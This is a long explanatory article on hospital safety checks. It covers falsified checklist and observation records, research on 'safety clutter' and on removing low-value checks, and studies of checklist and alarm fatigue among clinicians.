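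The layout of the record made things worse. The boxes for all three pauses were together, although the pauses could be hours apart and a different nurse might be on duty by the end. To tick the debrief (the hospital's sign-out) at the proper time, the nurse had to go back through the chart while colleagues were leaving and the room was being turned over for the next patient. It was easier to tick everything early, when she already had the record open. The nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs", and the researchers rarely saw one, but the debrief boxes were always ticked on the screens that nurses showed them.

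The nurses also had little power over the check they were vouching for. Surgeons generally led it, and the researchers never saw one stop to make sure the nurse could keep up. Staff described some surgeons as hostile or disrespectful, apparently without consequences. A nurse who honestly recorded "no" would, in practice, have been complaining about a surgeon with much more authority.

One nurse said the hospital had tried to discipline people for pre-charting but couldn't, because its software did not meet the nursing regulator's standards. Facey and colleagues call this arrangement a moral hazard, an insurance term for a situation in which people can take risks while others bear the consequences. Surgeons could skip the checklist without answering for it, while nurses risked a finding of misconduct and patients risked an error that nobody had checked for.

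Even a severe penalty may not prevent false entries if they are rarely discovered. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest "not done" always brings the nurse one unit of trouble, in explanations and awkward conversations. A false "yes" brings 200 units if it is discovered, but that happens only once in 1,000 times. The expected trouble from a false entry is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2 units, a fifth of that from an honest one. Doubling the penalty only raises it to 0.4. At the original penalty, an honest entry brings less trouble on average only when the chance of discovery is above one in 200. Probably few nurses do this calculation, and some would never make a false entry, but the incentive in this example favors one.

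The study covers one hospital and does not report what share of the forms nurses filled in early. Its evidence that funding or legal risk influenced the nurses is also weak. The nurses quoted talk about managers, error reports and the fear of forgetting a box, but none mentions provincial funding or being sued. Funding may have mattered to the people who set the 100% target, but the nurses had more immediate worries.

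### Other Canadian hospitals

Other hospitals had the same pressure to tick. Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed 51 staff from eight provinces by telephone in 2011, and only 17 of them worked in Ontario. One surgeon said that nurses tended to mark the checklist complete because the manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Yet other interviewees said that nothing happened to people who didn't do the checklist. So a nurse would be questioned for leaving a check blank, even though the team could skip it without consequences.

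Some records were inaccurate because the standard for completion was loose. One surgeon said that a checklist counted as complete if the team had done some part of it. Another said that the record did not show whether each item had been asked or who had been present. A nurse who ticks the box under such a rule may not consider the record false.

The interviews are more informative about why the checks themselves went wrong. Managers had often announced the checklist by memo or email, with little training, and some staff still did not know who was supposed to lead it. Hospitals changed the checklist, including who had to be present, to fit their existing routines, and so lost some of the conversations it was meant to start. Nurses had more paperwork and were reluctant to direct surgeons who resisted. Several doctors doubted that the checklist improved results or complained that it delayed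 the first incision. Most interviewees still thought it was useful, and a few knew of incidents it had prevented.

Only 22 of the 607 doctors and 29 of the 306 nurses invited took part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Most participants had used the checklist for a year or less, but early problems with a new checklist can't be the whole explanation, because those with longer experience gave similar answers and Facey and colleagues found much the same pressures several years later.

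### Emergency doctors' notes

If the problem were specific to the surgical checklist, doctors' ordinary notes should be more accurate. In 1995, the US federal agency that runs Medicare began tying payment to documentation, which gave doctors a reason to record long examinations. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency medicine residents with sound recordings and direct observation of 180 patient visits. The residents thought they were in a time-and-motion study.

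The researchers looked at two parts of the note, the review of systems and the physical examination. In the review of systems, the doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 body systems. The typical note covered all 14, but the recording supported only five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes, even though the researchers gave doctors the benefit of the doubt when a symptom could belong to more than one system. More than half of the notes used a stock statement that all other systems were negative, and ignoring that statement raises the figure to 54.2%. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 53.2% of the entries that could be verified.

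The unsupported entries were not spread evenly. The table shows how often a doctor recorded an examination that the observers had not seen.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen or genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
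| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

Doctors usually examined the part of the body the patient had come in about. Most of the doubtful entries concerned parts that probably had little to do with the problem. Doctors who do what they think the patient needs and then fill in the rest of the form might well produce this pattern, but general sloppiness would not.

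Payment is a plausible reason for filling in the rest, though the study doesn't prove it, and the researchers did not collect billing codes. They chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure made a difference, and each doctor's notes were about as accurate at one as at the other. That counts against local pressure, but not against national rules or a habit that doctors carry from job to job. Electronic templates may also have contributed, because a template can insert normal examination findings by default, so that a false entry takes less effort than a true one.

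The sample is small, and student observers may have missed some examinations. Three of the original 12 doctors withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose, citing privacy. If their notes were less accurate than average, the published figures overstate the accuracy of the whole group's notes.

### Observation logs on mental health wards

Some of the starkest false records come from mental health wards, where staff check on patients at set intervals and log each observation. At about 17.40 on 21 August 2020, a nurse in east London noticed that nobody had filled in the board for Mahamoud Ali at 17.00, 17.15 or 17.30. She completed all three entries and wrote that he was asleep. About 20 minutes later he was lying unresponsive on the floor of his room, and he died on 26 August. After the inquest, the coroner reported in *Mahamoud Ali* (Naqshbandi, 2024) that the trust had since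 identified 11 more deaths in which staff may have logged observations they had not made. The trust had been trying to improve observations since September 2022. In October 2023 it told staff that false records had increased regardless, although some of the increase could be due to closer scrutiny.

The trust then hired a human factors consultant, who examined 26 investigations into deaths and held workshops with ward staff. Her report, *Human factors analysis of therapeutic and physical health observations* (Carthey, 2024), notes that the false entries had not contributed to the August 2020 death. It also describes an incentive much like the one in the Canadian hospital. Every missed 15-minute observation required a separate incident report, and staff said that writing it could make them fall behind on the next observations. The audits counted missed observations from the log sheets alone,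 so they could not detect entries that staff had invented or written from memory.

Carthey also found many reasons why staff missed observations. Staff sometimes did them for five hours without a break, while patients asked for drinks and colleagues asked for help. They might also be carrying the emergency bleep. Some left the log board in the office because they were afraid a patient would use it as a weapon, then filled in several patients' entries when they got back. Those entries might be wrong, but the staff who wrote them had done the round.

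Another London case shows how staff can log checks at the scheduled times instead of the actual ones. A support worker was supposed to check every hour, on the half hour, that Najib Naagi was breathing. She logged observations at 4.30, 5.30 and 6.30. In *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the coroner, Hassell (2026), found from the ward's CCTV that the support worker had looked in at 4.48 and 6.18. She looked in again at 6.36, so the trust's solicitor argued that the number of observations was correct. But the log did not show the 90-minute gap, and Hassell rejected the argument. She wrote that one wrong entry cast doubt on the rest of the record, including whether Naagi had really been well and whether anyone had checked the other patients. Naagi died of natural causes. The trust later apologised, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS Trust admits inaccurate patient records after coroner's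 criticism*.

Evidence about motive is rarer, because people seldom explain a false entry unless a court asks them to. The BBC's *Health workers falsified checks of man found dead* covers an inquest into the death of a 23-year-old patient in Coventry. Staff should have checked him every 15 minutes but had left him alone for three hours. One worker admitted to a "habit" of rewriting observation notes "to get out of a situation", and another told the court that someone more senior had directed him to falsify them. At another inquest, covered by the Great Yarmouth Mercury, the court heard that staff at a Norfolk hospital were regularly "encouraged" to fake their observations. In these two hospitals, the pressure seems to have come from people as well as from the design of forms.

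Inquests can't show how common this is, since they look only at wards where someone has died. It also happens outside Britain, where an Australian coroner found falsified observation charts (Truscott, 2019, *Inquest into the death of Harold Edwards (a pseudonym)*). BBC's *Mental health staff falsified records and assaulted patients* reports that inspectors saw an example even during their own visit to a Nottingham ward.

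### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described "decoupling", a gap between an organisation's official rules and its daily work. They argued that organisations adopt many rules because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them, whether or not the rules help with the work. When a rule gets in the way, the organisation keeps it for show and carries on much as before. It also has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. A hospital that sends the government an unaudited percentage fits the description well.

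In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling: policy–practice decoupling, in which people do not follow the rule, and means–ends decoupling, in which they follow it but it does little to achieve its purpose. A debrief that was ticked off but never took place is an example of the first.

Carthey's report gives a good example of the second. The observation sheets have codes for each patient's whereabouts, so staff find the patient, write down the code and move on. Observations are partly meant for spending time with the patient and noticing how he or she is. A ward could make every observation on time and record it truthfully without doing this.

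The distinction matters because enforcement may reduce one kind while increasing the other. Bromley and Powell argued that as outside scrutiny grows, organisations find it harder to ignore their rules and become more likely to follow them to no useful effect. A hospital that punished every missing debrief might get a debrief after every operation, but one read out while staff are getting ready to leave.

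The decoupling in the Canadian case can be explained without a plot by management. The ministry collected a number, managers followed up on blank boxes and nurses cleared the errors, so everyone could do their own part as asked and the record would still be wrong.

### Incentives, carelessness or disbelief

Carelessness must account for part of the mismatch, because some records leave out checks that took place, as in Copenhagen and Graz. But carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions, and most of the errors are checks wrongly marked "done". It also doesn't explain why the doubtful entries in emergency notes cluster in examinations of little relevance, or why nurses tick a whole form before an operation has begun. Hospitals still often respond as if carelessness were the cause. In the East London investigations, 43 of the 177 recommendations were simply reminders to staff to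 comply with a policy or procedure.

A stronger rival explanation is that staff do not believe the checks are useful. Staff at the Canadian hospital doubted that debriefs were relevant, and the emergency doctors presumably saw little reason to look in the ears of a patient with stomach pain. Disbelief is a good explanation for skipping a check, but on its own it predicts that staff would leave the box blank or openly refuse. It probably also makes a false tick easier, because lying about a pointless check feels harmless.

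If incentives explain why staff record checks that did not happen, a hospital where nobody chases the paperwork should have more blank forms. One Tunisian university hospital comes close to this situation. It had no formal checklist policy, and a nurse manager said that nobody checked whether teams used the checklist. Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues (2026) reviewed the paper records of 760 operations there over 19 months in *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital*. Only 302 (39.7%) contained a checklist. The share averaged 42.5% while a project team was training and reminding staff, and 29.4% in the four months afterwards. It was about 10% for emergencies.

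Staff left gaps in about a third of the 302 forms that did exist, and more than half of the missing ticks were at the sign-out. Teams in the Canadian hospital also seldom paused for the sign-out, but the nurses ticked its boxes anyway.

The comparison supports the incentive explanation but does not prove it. The two hospitals differ in staffing, money and many other ways, and one used paper while the other used a computer. The Tunisian researchers did not watch any of the operations, so some teams may have done the checks without filling in a form, and some completed forms may record checks that did not happen. One nurse told them that staff sometimes ticked the boxes quickly because the surgeon was impatient, which can happen without an audit.

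A few Tunisian interviewees wanted the checklist moved into the electronic record so that it would be harder to ignore. The Canadian nurses already had an electronic form, and they filled it in before the surgeon made the first cut.

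## How safety checks accumulate and why they are seldom removed

The compliance form that the Canadian nurses filled in early was an addition to the checklist, and it is hard to see how it helped surgical patients.

Drew Rae and colleagues named this kind of work "safety clutter" in 2018, defining it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that "do not contribute to the safety of operational work". In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) quote and refine this definition, drawing on discussions with 29 construction safety professionals and about 200 hours on building sites. They treat clutter mostly as a feature of how people carry out an activity, not of the activity itself. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* gives the example of a hazard briefing, which can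 be valuable, but probably not to a crew that hears the same information at three meetings in one day.

Clutter by duplication arises when two activities do the same job. Healthcare staff surveyed for *Identifying Safety Practices Perceived as Low Value* (Halligan, Janes and colleagues, 2023) complained of writing the same information in several documents, or once on paper and again on a computer. Rae and colleagues also describe generalisation, the application of a rule to people or situations it doesn't fit. A British respondent to the survey described hourly night checks on patients who show no sign of wanting to harm themselves, and said the light only wakes them up. Over-specification turns a simple precaution into a long procedure.

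Raheemy and colleagues also describe obsolete practices, which continue out of habit after the reason for them has gone. For example, *Joint Commission cuts standards by 50% in sweeping overhaul*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that the accreditation rules for American hospitals included a standard on smoking until the end of 2025, although the law already required every hospital to be smoke-free.

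### Why the list grows

Rae and colleagues identified two imbalances behind safety clutter. The first is that adding a safety task is easier than removing one. The second is that accidents and outside pressure often prompt additions, but organisations seldom have occasion to consider which tasks they could drop. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* reports that none of the organisations in the 2018 study required evidence before adding an activity.

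After a patient is harmed, relatives and inspectors want to know what will change, and a manager can announce a new check the same week. The check then tends to spread. AIHS describes how corrective actions after serious accidents often become blanket requirements that also cover work where the risk is absent. One site superintendent complained, "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not."

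Removing a check is harder than adding one. Anyone who wants to remove it has to show that it does no good, and usually nobody has that evidence, because nobody asked for evidence of benefit when the check was introduced. They also take a personal risk. If a manager drops a one-minute check that a hospital performs 40,000 times a year, the nurses save nearly 670 hours in total, but each of them notices only a minute here and there. If a patient later comes to harm that the check might have prevented, everybody will know who dropped it. A manager who keeps a useless check will probably never have to explain the hours it wastes every year.

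A hospital can accumulate a long list of checks even if it adds only modestly more than it removes. In a made-up example, a hospital adds 12 checks a year and removes 2% of the existing ones. The total grows until it levels off at 600, where 2% equals 12. Removing 4% a year would lower that limit to 300, as would halving the number of new checks. A hospital therefore can't judge its burden by looking only at what it added this year.

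### Seventy-five policies for one broken hip

Before she studied the east London observation logs, the consultant Jane Carthey tried to count the rules that NHS staff work under. In *Breaking the rules* (2011), Carthey, Walker and colleagues traced the typical path of an elderly patient through emergency surgery for a broken hip and estimated that 75 clinical guidelines and hospital policies applied to it.

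| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Guidelines and policies for one emergency hip patient | About 75 |
| Policies and guidelines on the intranets of three London hospital trusts | 192 to 457 per trust |
| Organisations publishing guidelines relevant to anaesthesia | 21 |
| Publishers of guidelines listed by the former NHS Library | 152 |
| Length of one medicines policy | 122 pages |

The NHS Library's list also had 17 references to guidelines on how to develop guidelines. Some of the policies, such as rules about wearing Crocs in operating theatres, obviously came from single incidents. Trusts had a financial motive for others, because the NHS's insurer gave them a discount only if they had certain risk policies. Carthey and colleagues concluded that a head of anaesthesia could not, in practice, comply with everything.

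Having too many rules can be dangerous as well as tedious. Carthey and colleagues cite an inquiry into the death of a patient who was given the cancer drug vincristine by spinal injection. The inquiry found two versions of the haematology guidelines on the ward. The protocol also referred to a more detailed protocol for such drugs, but did not give its name or location.

The figure of 75 is a 2011 estimate, and it counts documents rather than checks. Some policies require nothing of bedside nurses, while others may contain dozens of steps. The count also does not measure how much time the policies take. One person in the construction study reported spending more than 90 minutes every morning on overlapping forms, but people who are fed up with forms may not be reliable judges of how long they take.

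### What staff would drop

Halligan and colleagues asked healthcare staff which safety practices they considered useless. They recruited 526 people in the UK in 2018 and 2019 and 515 in Australia in 2020, through social media and on the wards of two hospitals. Participants completed the sentence "It is a waste of time doing 'X' because it doesn't make care safer", and could give more than one answer. The 1,041 participants gave 1,394 answers. After the researchers discarded those that were blank, vague or not about a safety practice, 339 remained from the UK and 460 from Australia.

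| Category | UK mentions | Australian mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 73 | 196 |
| Duplication | 43 | 34 |
| Intentional rounding | 27 | Not in the top four |
| Incident reporting | 25 | Not in the top four |
| Mandatory training | Not in the top four | 40 |
| Clinicians doing administrative tasks | Not in the top four | 25 |

Intentional rounding means visiting every patient at set times, usually hourly, to ask about pain, position and personal needs. Paperwork was the most common answer in both countries, making up about 22% of the usable answers in the UK and 43% in Australia. The paperwork staff named most often was risk assessments, such as scoring a patient's chance of falling or developing pressure sores. The most common example of duplication in the UK was a second person checking medication.

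Respondents objected most often to blanket policies, and second most often to work that seemed meant to protect staff or the employer. One Australian wrote that a form "doesn't make patients safer" but lets nurses score 100% on audits. The Canadian nurses described something similar.

These answers are a reasonable guide to which practices may be useless, but they don't prove that any of them are. Halligan and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase "a waste of time" may have prompted people to name tasks they disliked. Some respondents objected only to who did a task, such as pharmacists who thought that technicians could check the controlled drugs. Australian respondents named hand hygiene training more often than any other type of mandatory training, but good training does improve hand hygiene, so the sensible response is to make it less onerous. The survey also doesn't measure how widely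 staff share an opinion. Intentional rounding received 27 mentions among 526 people, and we don't know what the others thought of it.

### Attempts at removal

Campaigns such as Choosing Wisely, in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should question, have tried to reduce care that does little good. In *Decluttering for safety*, Shamsan, Rea and colleagues (2026) ask whether hospitals can simply apply the same approaches to safety practices.

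A doctor can decide not to order a useless scan, but a nurse can't stop filling in a form that her employer audits. Education alone is therefore less likely to get rid of useless forms than useless scans, since the nurse may already agree that the form is useless. Safety checks are also harder to test. A scan is supposed to help the patient who gets it, so trials can test whether it does, whereas many safety checks are supposed to prevent something that almost never happens.

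Researchers have tested removing checks where the harm is common enough to count. Hospitals often give each patient a score for the risk of falling, the assessment that British staff named most often. Morris, Haines and colleagues (2021), in *Divesting from a Scored Hospital Fall Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)*, randomly assigned hospitals to keep the score or to rely on clinical reasoning. Hospitals that kept the score had 3.84 falls per 1,000 bed days, compared with 3.11 in those that dropped it. After adjustment for each hospital's earlier record, the rate was 22% lower without the score (95% confidence interval 5% to 36% lower). The review *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals* (2022) describes another trial, on nine hospital units, which found that dropping the score saved time but found no effect on falls.

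The staff seem to have been right about the falls score. But the trial by Morris and colleagues lasted only three months and recorded seven serious events, four with the score and three without, which is far too few to show whether dropping it affects serious injuries. The hospitals also replaced the score with clinical judgement, so the result doesn't support ignoring falls altogether.

The evidence on bed alarms, which sound when a patient gets up, is less clear. *Bed Alarms for the Prevention of Falls in Hospitals* (Haines, Pu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 18 Melbourne wards to reduce or eliminate them. The researchers had agreed in advance to accept up to two more falls per 1,000 patient days. Eliminating the alarms came with 1.13 more falls per 1,000 patient days, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.58 fewer to 3.83 more. Because that interval includes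 zero and extends above two, the trial could not show that the alarms prevented falls or that removing them was acceptable.

If 1.13 were the true difference, a trial would need nearly ten times as much data to bring the upper end below two. On the same evidence, therefore, a hospital that requires proof of benefit will drop its alarms, while one that keeps every practice until someone proves it useless will keep them. The second rule is the usual one, and it favours existing practices even if nobody had to prove they worked when they were introduced.

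The University of Florida's *Choosing Wisely* trial should provide more evidence on methods of removing safety practices. It covers 24 sites and uses education, performance feedback and respected colleagues to persuade hospital units to give up fall alarms. Units receive either intensive or light coaching. For *In the name of safety*, Halligan (2023) worked with hospital staff and other stakeholders to design a way of stopping one form of double-checking medicines.

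### The Joint Commission's cut

The most ambitious removal so far came from the Joint Commission, a non-profit body that inspects and accredits American hospitals. It announced in a press release that it was removing 714 requirements from its hospital programme (Joint Commission, 2025). In its July newsletter, it put the reduction at 48% of "elements of performance", the individual points that hospitals must meet, from 1 January 2026 (Joint Commission, 2025). Becker's Hospital Review reported a fall from 1,551 to 774, or 50%. The figures differ slightly, perhaps because they count different things, but each amounts to a cut of roughly half.

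Halving the number of requirements does not necessarily halve the work. AHE, an American association for managers of hospital cleaning and environmental services, warned its members that the requirements had been "consolidated, not eliminated". The Joint Commission's *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025), which tracks what happened to each requirement, contains many examples. Seven requirements on hazardous materials became one requirement with five parts, so the count fell by six while most of the duties remained. Other items moved into the guide that inspectors use. The Joint Commission did remove the requirement to enforce a smoking policy.

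The Joint Commission had little choice about much of the rest, because it has to enforce the federal conditions for treating Medicare patients. Shortening the accreditation manual also doesn't remove the forms that hospitals wrote to satisfy the longer one. Somebody in each hospital still has to decide to drop those forms, and risks the same blame as before.

The Joint Commission had cut requirements before. It approved the deletion of 131 hospital requirements in 2016, as Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission recently OK'd deletion of 131 requirements* (2016) reported, and it announced a reduction of 400 more in 2023. It also kept adding rules. In the year of the largest cut, it approved a new standard for obstetric services to match federal rules, although this replaced older requirements on maternal safety, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 Joint Commission moves*.

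### Rare errors and deliberate overlap

How the Joint Commission chose its first deletions of 2023 illustrates a risk of removing requirements. *Reducing the Burden* (Petrovic, 2023) explains that reviewers began with requirements that went beyond government regulations, had been in force for at least three years, and had been cited by inspectors five times or fewer in full surveys between 2017 and 2019. They then looked into why each had so few citations. A requirement might rarely be cited because every hospital already complied, another rule covered the same ground, or inspectors couldn't assess it consistently.

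That second step is essential because few citations may mean either that a rule is pointless or that hospitals obey it and it works. Widespread compliance is a good reason for inspectors to stop checking a practice, but not for hospitals to abandon it.

Staff have similar difficulty judging rare events. Suppose a serious mix-up reaches a particular check once in 100,000 operations, and the check always catches it. A nurse who attends 500 operations a year for 30 years performs the check 15,000 times and has about a 14% chance of ever seeing it catch a mix-up. Most such nurses would retire without seeing it catch one, and could sincerely describe it in a survey as a waste of time. A trial wouldn't help much, since it would need about a million operations to observe ten mix-ups.

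Overlap can also be deliberate, because a second check can catch errors that the first one misses. Rae argues in the podcast episode *What is safety clutter?* that when two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary, but that is too strong for checks that sometimes fail. If two people each miss 10% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But if the second person mostly trusts the first and overlooks 80% of the errors the first overlooked, 8% still get through. The second check then takes as much time as the first but adds very little.

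Some checks that look like duplicates serve different purposes. The WHO checklist covers the patient's identity at both the sign-in and the time-out, but the surgeon need not be present at the sign-in, so the later check can catch a surgeon who has the wrong patient in mind.

### Telling clutter from a check that seldom catches anything

A fair test has to ignore how often anyone remembers the check working. It should start by naming the error that the check is meant to catch. If nobody can name one, the check is probably clutter. Otherwise, the harm it prevents in a year is roughly

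*N* × *p* × *c* × (1 − *b*)

In this formula, *N* is the number of times staff do the check each year, *p* is how often the error is present when they do it, *c* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *b* is the chance that a later safeguard would have caught it anyway. Records from many hospitals are the best source for *p*, because one hospital sees too few errors. To measure *c*, a hospital can plant errors in drills and see how often staff catch them. The value has to reflect the check as staff do it in practice, not as the policy describes it.

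A hypothetical group of hospitals performs 50,000 operations a year on paired organs or limbs. After a surgeon operates on the wrong knee, the group requires a second nurse to check, before the anaesthetic, that the consent form and the scan show the same side. The check takes one minute per operation, or 833 hours a year. The form and scan disagree in one of every 10,000 operations, or five times a year. In drills, nurses catch 80% of planted mismatches. The time-out, which comes later, would catch 90% of the real ones.

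The check therefore prevents 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.4 wrong-side operations a year, or one every two and a half years. Preventing one takes about 2,080 hours of nursing time, a little more than one nurse's full working year. Many people would consider that time well spent to avoid removing a healthy kidney, though a hospital should also ask what else those hours could achieve. A nurse who does the check 500 times a year would find a mismatch only about once in 25 years.

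| How the check works in practice | Wrong-side operations prevented per year | Nursing hours for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses catch 80%, time-out catches 90% | 0.4 | 2,080 |
| Nurses catch 5% because most tick without looking, time-out catches 90% | 0.025 | 33,300 |
| Nurses copy the side from the consent form to a second form | 0 | No number of hours is enough |
| Nurses catch 80%, time-out catches only 50% | 2 | 420 |

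The error is equally rare in every row, so rarity doesn't make a check clutter. Copying the consent form is clutter because it could never reveal a mistake on that form. A check that nurses tick without looking is nearly as wasteful, but the hospitals could fix it instead of dropping it. The hours exclude any effect of repetition on the attention staff give to other checks, which would increase the burden in every row.

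The reliability of the time-out is probably the least certain number in this calculation. In Copenhagen, teams hardly ever mentioned the scans at the time-out, although most records had that item ticked. A manager who trusted such records might remove the second nurse's comparison as a duplicate, even though it was the only time anybody looked at the scan.

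## What repetition and false alarms do to attention

Four days after an operation to replace a heart valve, a patient in a British hospital had a cardiac arrest on the ward. The pacemaker and defibrillator leads were missing from the resuscitation trolley, so staff took considerably longer to restore the patient's circulation. Someone had ticked the leads as present at the trolley's daily check, and nobody had removed them since. Corbett (2025) describes the case in *CORESS Feedback*, written for a confidential reporting scheme for surgeons. The person who reported it suspected checklist fatigue. Staff had found the list slow and complicated, and thought it unnecessary because "usually, nothing was wrong".

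Checklist fatigue occurs when the number, length or repetition of checks reduces the attention staff give them. Staff can also tick a box without properly doing the check for other reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | A nurse misreads a label at the end of a night shift | Rest |
| Time pressure | Staff fill in the form early because the operating list is late | More time |
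| Disbelief | A surgeon thinks introductions are silly from the first day | Evidence that the check works |
| Checklist fatigue | A nurse who believes in the trolley check has done it 500 times and no longer really looks | Fewer, shorter or less repetitive checks |

Another of Corbett's cases looks more like a result of time pressure. A surgeon who had expected to spend the day in clinic arrived late and found that she was due to operate. An unfamiliar briefing then delayed the operating list further. To "save time", somebody had already recorded the surgical site as marked when it was not, and she removed the wrong piece of skin.

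Datt (2024) is a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine during surgery. In *The checklist checkup & checklist fatigue*, he admits that he gives his checklist too little attention, "especially when I have time", so time pressure can't explain these lapses. He tends to memorise the checklist, and has caught himself ticking items without attending to them. He blames his own attitude, but also unnecessary items such as an instruction to restock the cart.

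Disbelief is harder to separate from fatigue, because years of finding nothing can persuade people that a check is useless. But disbelief can also occur without fatigue. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that staff did not rely on their computer system's alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". The trolley staff could have thought the check was useless, been fatigued or lacked time, and one case report can't show which.

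### Alarms in intensive care

Researchers know much more about alarm fatigue than about checklist fatigue. Staff with alarm fatigue respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after exposure to many that needed no action. These responses are easier to measure because a monitor logs when each alarm starts and a camera can show when somebody comes, whereas nothing comparable records whether a nurse looked at a trolley.

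For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

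Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems with the recorded traces and judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can produce a trace that resembles a lethal rhythm. A single patient with a weak electrical signal accounted for 45% of the alarms, so the percentage might be quite different in another month.

Even the true alarms seldom required treatment. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines start to recommend drugs. But all 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

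### Why a good monitor mostly gives false alarms

Poor equipment is only part of the reason. Suppose that 1% of patients are in danger when a monitor assesses them. The monitor sounds for 95% of the patients in danger (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the rest (its specificity). For 10,000 patients, the results are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger | 95 | 5 | 100 |
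| Not in danger | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, are true. The monitor gives a false alarm for just one safe patient in ten, but safe patients outnumber endangered ones 99 to 1, so false alarms far outnumber true ones.

Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because only 100 of the 1,090 alarms, or 9%, would be true. Raising specificity to 99% would cut false alarms to 99 and make about half of all alarms true. Hospitals may be reluctant to give up any sensitivity to achieve this, because missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than making an unnecessary trip to the bedside.

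The table also assumes one assessment per patient, but a real monitor assesses continuously. If it made 24 independent assessments a day, a safe patient would have a 92% chance of setting off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9^24). In practice, errors tend to cluster in particular patients, as they did in San Francisco, so the burden falls very unevenly on nurses.

### How quickly nurses respond

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure what staff did about them. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a Philadelphia children's hospital, using up to six small cameras in patients' rooms. They counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly detected a problem that led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition,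 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window when a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled response | Ward, observed median |
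|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 16.0 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

The modelled times roughly double or triple from top to bottom. In the last column, however, the median response on the ward was fastest for the patients with the most alarms. The slowdown there came from the alarms that went unanswered longest. In the busiest group, nurses took 57.6 minutes to get to three-quarters of the alarms, compared with 17.8 minutes in the quietest. That looks more like nurses dealing promptly with some alarms and leaving others for a very long time than like a general dulling of attention.

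Alarm fatigue could explain these delays, but so could workload. A child whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may be on a busier ward or have a busier nurse, and the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for this. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only one other study that had compared alarm burden with response time. In that study, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. But the study found no link between response time and exposure to *false* alarms, which would be the most important evidence for alarm fatigue.

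The Philadelphia group then ran a larger study on one unit, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. This time the statistical model included characteristics of the nurse, the patient and the shift. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of recent non-actionable alarms no longer had a detectable association with response time. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms.

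Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the larger study were actionable, or about one in 235. At two minutes per alarm, a nurse would spend nearly eight hours on alarms for every actionable one. Yet nurses reached the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. They could apparently predict fairly well which alarms would matter, though 50 is a small sample. They also responded a little more slowly with each hour of the shift, which may just be tiredness. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than the rest, perhaps because they had not yet learned which alarms could wait.

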